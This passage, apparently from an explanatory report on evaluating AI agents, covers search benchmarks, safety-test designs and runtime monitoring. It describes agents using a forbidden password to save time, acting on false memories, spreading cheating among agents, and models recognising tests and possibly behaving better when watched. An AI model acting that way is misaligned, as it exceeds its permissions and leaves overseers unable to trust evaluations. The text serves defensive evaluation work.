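| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% right | 10.4% right | 83.3% right |

A better search engine more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy without any change to the model. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both had to search with the better engine, but by only 10 when both received the evidence directly. Most of its lead therefore came from searching, not from understanding what it read. GPT-4.1 made about nine searches per question, while Qwen3-32B made about one despite being prompted to use the tool.

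The amount of reasoning also changed how often a model searched. With the same vector search, the open model gpt-oss-20B made about 2 searches per question and got 13.4% right on its low reasoning setting. On its high setting, it made about 24 searches per question and got 34.6% right. Someone reviewing the architecture would find the same loop and tools in both cases.

These scores date from 2025 and describe old models, but the method still applies. Its main weakness is limited realism. Agents normally saw only the start of each document, and for 13.5% of questions, the answer was missing from the excerpt of every document that contained it. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool to open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. Chen and colleagues also enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents. Vector search still beat keyword search there for Qwen3-32B, but its lead shrank from 6.9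 points to 1.7. The ranking of the search engines therefore seems more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

### What a safety evaluation adds

An agent could score highly on all of these tests while getting the right answer in an unacceptable way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome, including how often an agent violates a constraint, how complete its log is and how often attacks on it succeed. Evaluators also have to create situations in which violations are likely.

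Evaluators can create one such situation by tempting the agent with a password it isn't permitted to use. They leave the password in a readable file and assign a task that it would make easier. In one version, a slower permitted route also leads to the answer. In another, no permitted route exists, and the agent should stop and explain. If the agent uses the password only when it has no other way to finish, it may need training on impossible tasks, but if it does so just to save time, it has a broader problem.

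Tests of memory should check whether an agent can use good entries as well as reject bad ones, since an agent that ignored its memory would pass any test of rejection. *MemHarness* (2026) describes a way to test both. In one example, an agent has a stored memory that it should click "Buy Now" after selecting the required options. The agent should follow this memory in the original case, but reject it when the evaluators change one fact so that the price exceeds the user's $50 limit. The rest of the page stays almost the same, so the agent can't pass by noticing odd formatting.

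An agent's memory can be sound but no longer apply, or it can contain a false association. To test for false associations, *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* describes five levels of questions that differ in how strongly they draw the agent's attention to the association. An agent might ignore a false memory when a question barely touches on it but rely on it when the question brings it to mind. Evaluators can then correct the entry and check whether the agent's behaviour returns to normal, including on tasks that use notes derived from the false entry. Mishra and colleagues say that tests of memory over hundreds of turns remain highly underdeveloped.

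Tests of stopping and escalation should penalise an agent for doing either too rarely or too often. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks require a person's approval. An agent that asks for approval on all 100 will cover those 10, but it saves nobody any work, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Mishra and colleagues claim that pausing for human input "guarantees safety in high-stakes environments", yet they also list tired reviewers approving everything as a way it can fail. Evaluators therefore have to test the person and the agent together. They should also order the agent to stop halfway through a task and check that everything it started has stopped too.

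To find side effects, evaluators can record the state of the environment before and after a run and check every difference against a list of permitted changes. For a coding agent, this means inspecting files, messages, accounts and running processes as well as the test results. This comparison misses information that the agent only read or sent elsewhere, so evaluators also need a log of its outgoing requests.

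An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among other agents. To check, evaluators can run it alone, with honest agents, and with agents whose cheating it can see. Ten groups of 100 agents that can read one another's work are not 1,000 independent trials, because one agent's cheating may spread through its whole group. For some questions, the sample size is closer to ten. Ali and colleagues cite research that traces most failures of multi-agent systems to specification and coordination, which tests of individual agents would miss.

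Averaging these results into one score would let good answers offset a serious violation. Ali and colleagues instead propose that a system must pass certain governance checks before anyone scores it. Their trial at a bank had not reached this stage. In the trial's credit-risk scenario, the panel judged how well each platform adapted to the subject, not whether its output was correct.

### Monitoring in use

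Tests before deployment cover only a small sample of the situations an agent will meet. Flehmig and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. Even with a perfect test score, the agent could fail in use if it met an unfamiliar pattern of sensor readings.

They propose a monitor with two layers. The first flags inputs that differ from what the system learned in training. The second then gives a human operator information about the system's internal operations, so the operator can judge whether the system is failing or has adapted successfully. If it is failing, the operator can switch to a fallback procedure.

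The second layer is necessary because many alerts will be false. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. An operator who had to investigate all 585 might miss the important ones.

Flehmig and colleagues present a design but no test results, and they assume other security measures deal with attackers. Their detector would also miss misconduct on familiar inputs, such as a coding agent cheating on an ordinary test. Detecting that requires a monitor that checks actions, like the controls in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, which include checking plans against constraints, blocking forbidden tool calls and keeping tamper-evident logs.

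### Finite tests and test awareness

No finite number of successful runs can prove that an agent is safe. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent runs without a failure. So after 3,000 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for situations like those in the test. A company that ran the agent a million times could still see hundreds of failures.

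A larger sample doesn't help if the agent behaves differently during tests. Models sometimes write that they are in a simulation, as newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated exercise. Such a remark makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, although it doesn't show that the model has changed its behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 90% of the time during evaluation, evaluators measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, its rate there is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%. The evaluation would understate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of almost five.

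This source of error would disappear if the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the suspicion arises in both tests and real work. They can also make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual jobs, and compare the results with what monitors find after deployment. These measures help little if the model can recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

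### Matching claims to evidence

The evidence a buyer or regulator should ask for depends on the claim. The last column lists evidence that people might mistake for support.

| Claim about a system | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It has the four structural features | Code and settings that show the loop, run-time queries, tools and working memory | A polished demonstration |
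| The model decides the next step | Code, or runs in which changing only the model's reply changes the kind of step | A loop that contains a model |
| It does a task reliably | Repeated runs of each task under varied conditions, with every failure reported | One success, or the best of ten runs |
| Its answers depend on what it retrieves | Worse answers without the evidence, and different answers when the evidence changes | Correct citations |
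| It searches well | Comparisons with the same documents and search engine | A higher final score on the live web |
| A particular step causes its failures | Runs with a known fault planted at that step, compared with runs without it | A suspicious step in a failed run |
| It respects its limits | Tests with forbidden shortcuts and impossible tasks, plus a record of side effects | Right answers, or a written promise to follow the rules |
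| It recovers from false memories | Runs before the change, after it and after the repair, including tasks that use derived entries | Deletion of the false entry |
| It works safely alongside other agents | Repeated tests of whole groups, with honest and dishonest members | Good behaviour alone |
| It can't cause a particular harm | An enforced limit that blocks the harm, with verification of the limit and its assumptions | Many runs without that harm |
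| It is safe enough for a particular job | A stated list of harms and acceptable rates, evidence on each one, and monitoring in use | The label "agentic", or any single score |
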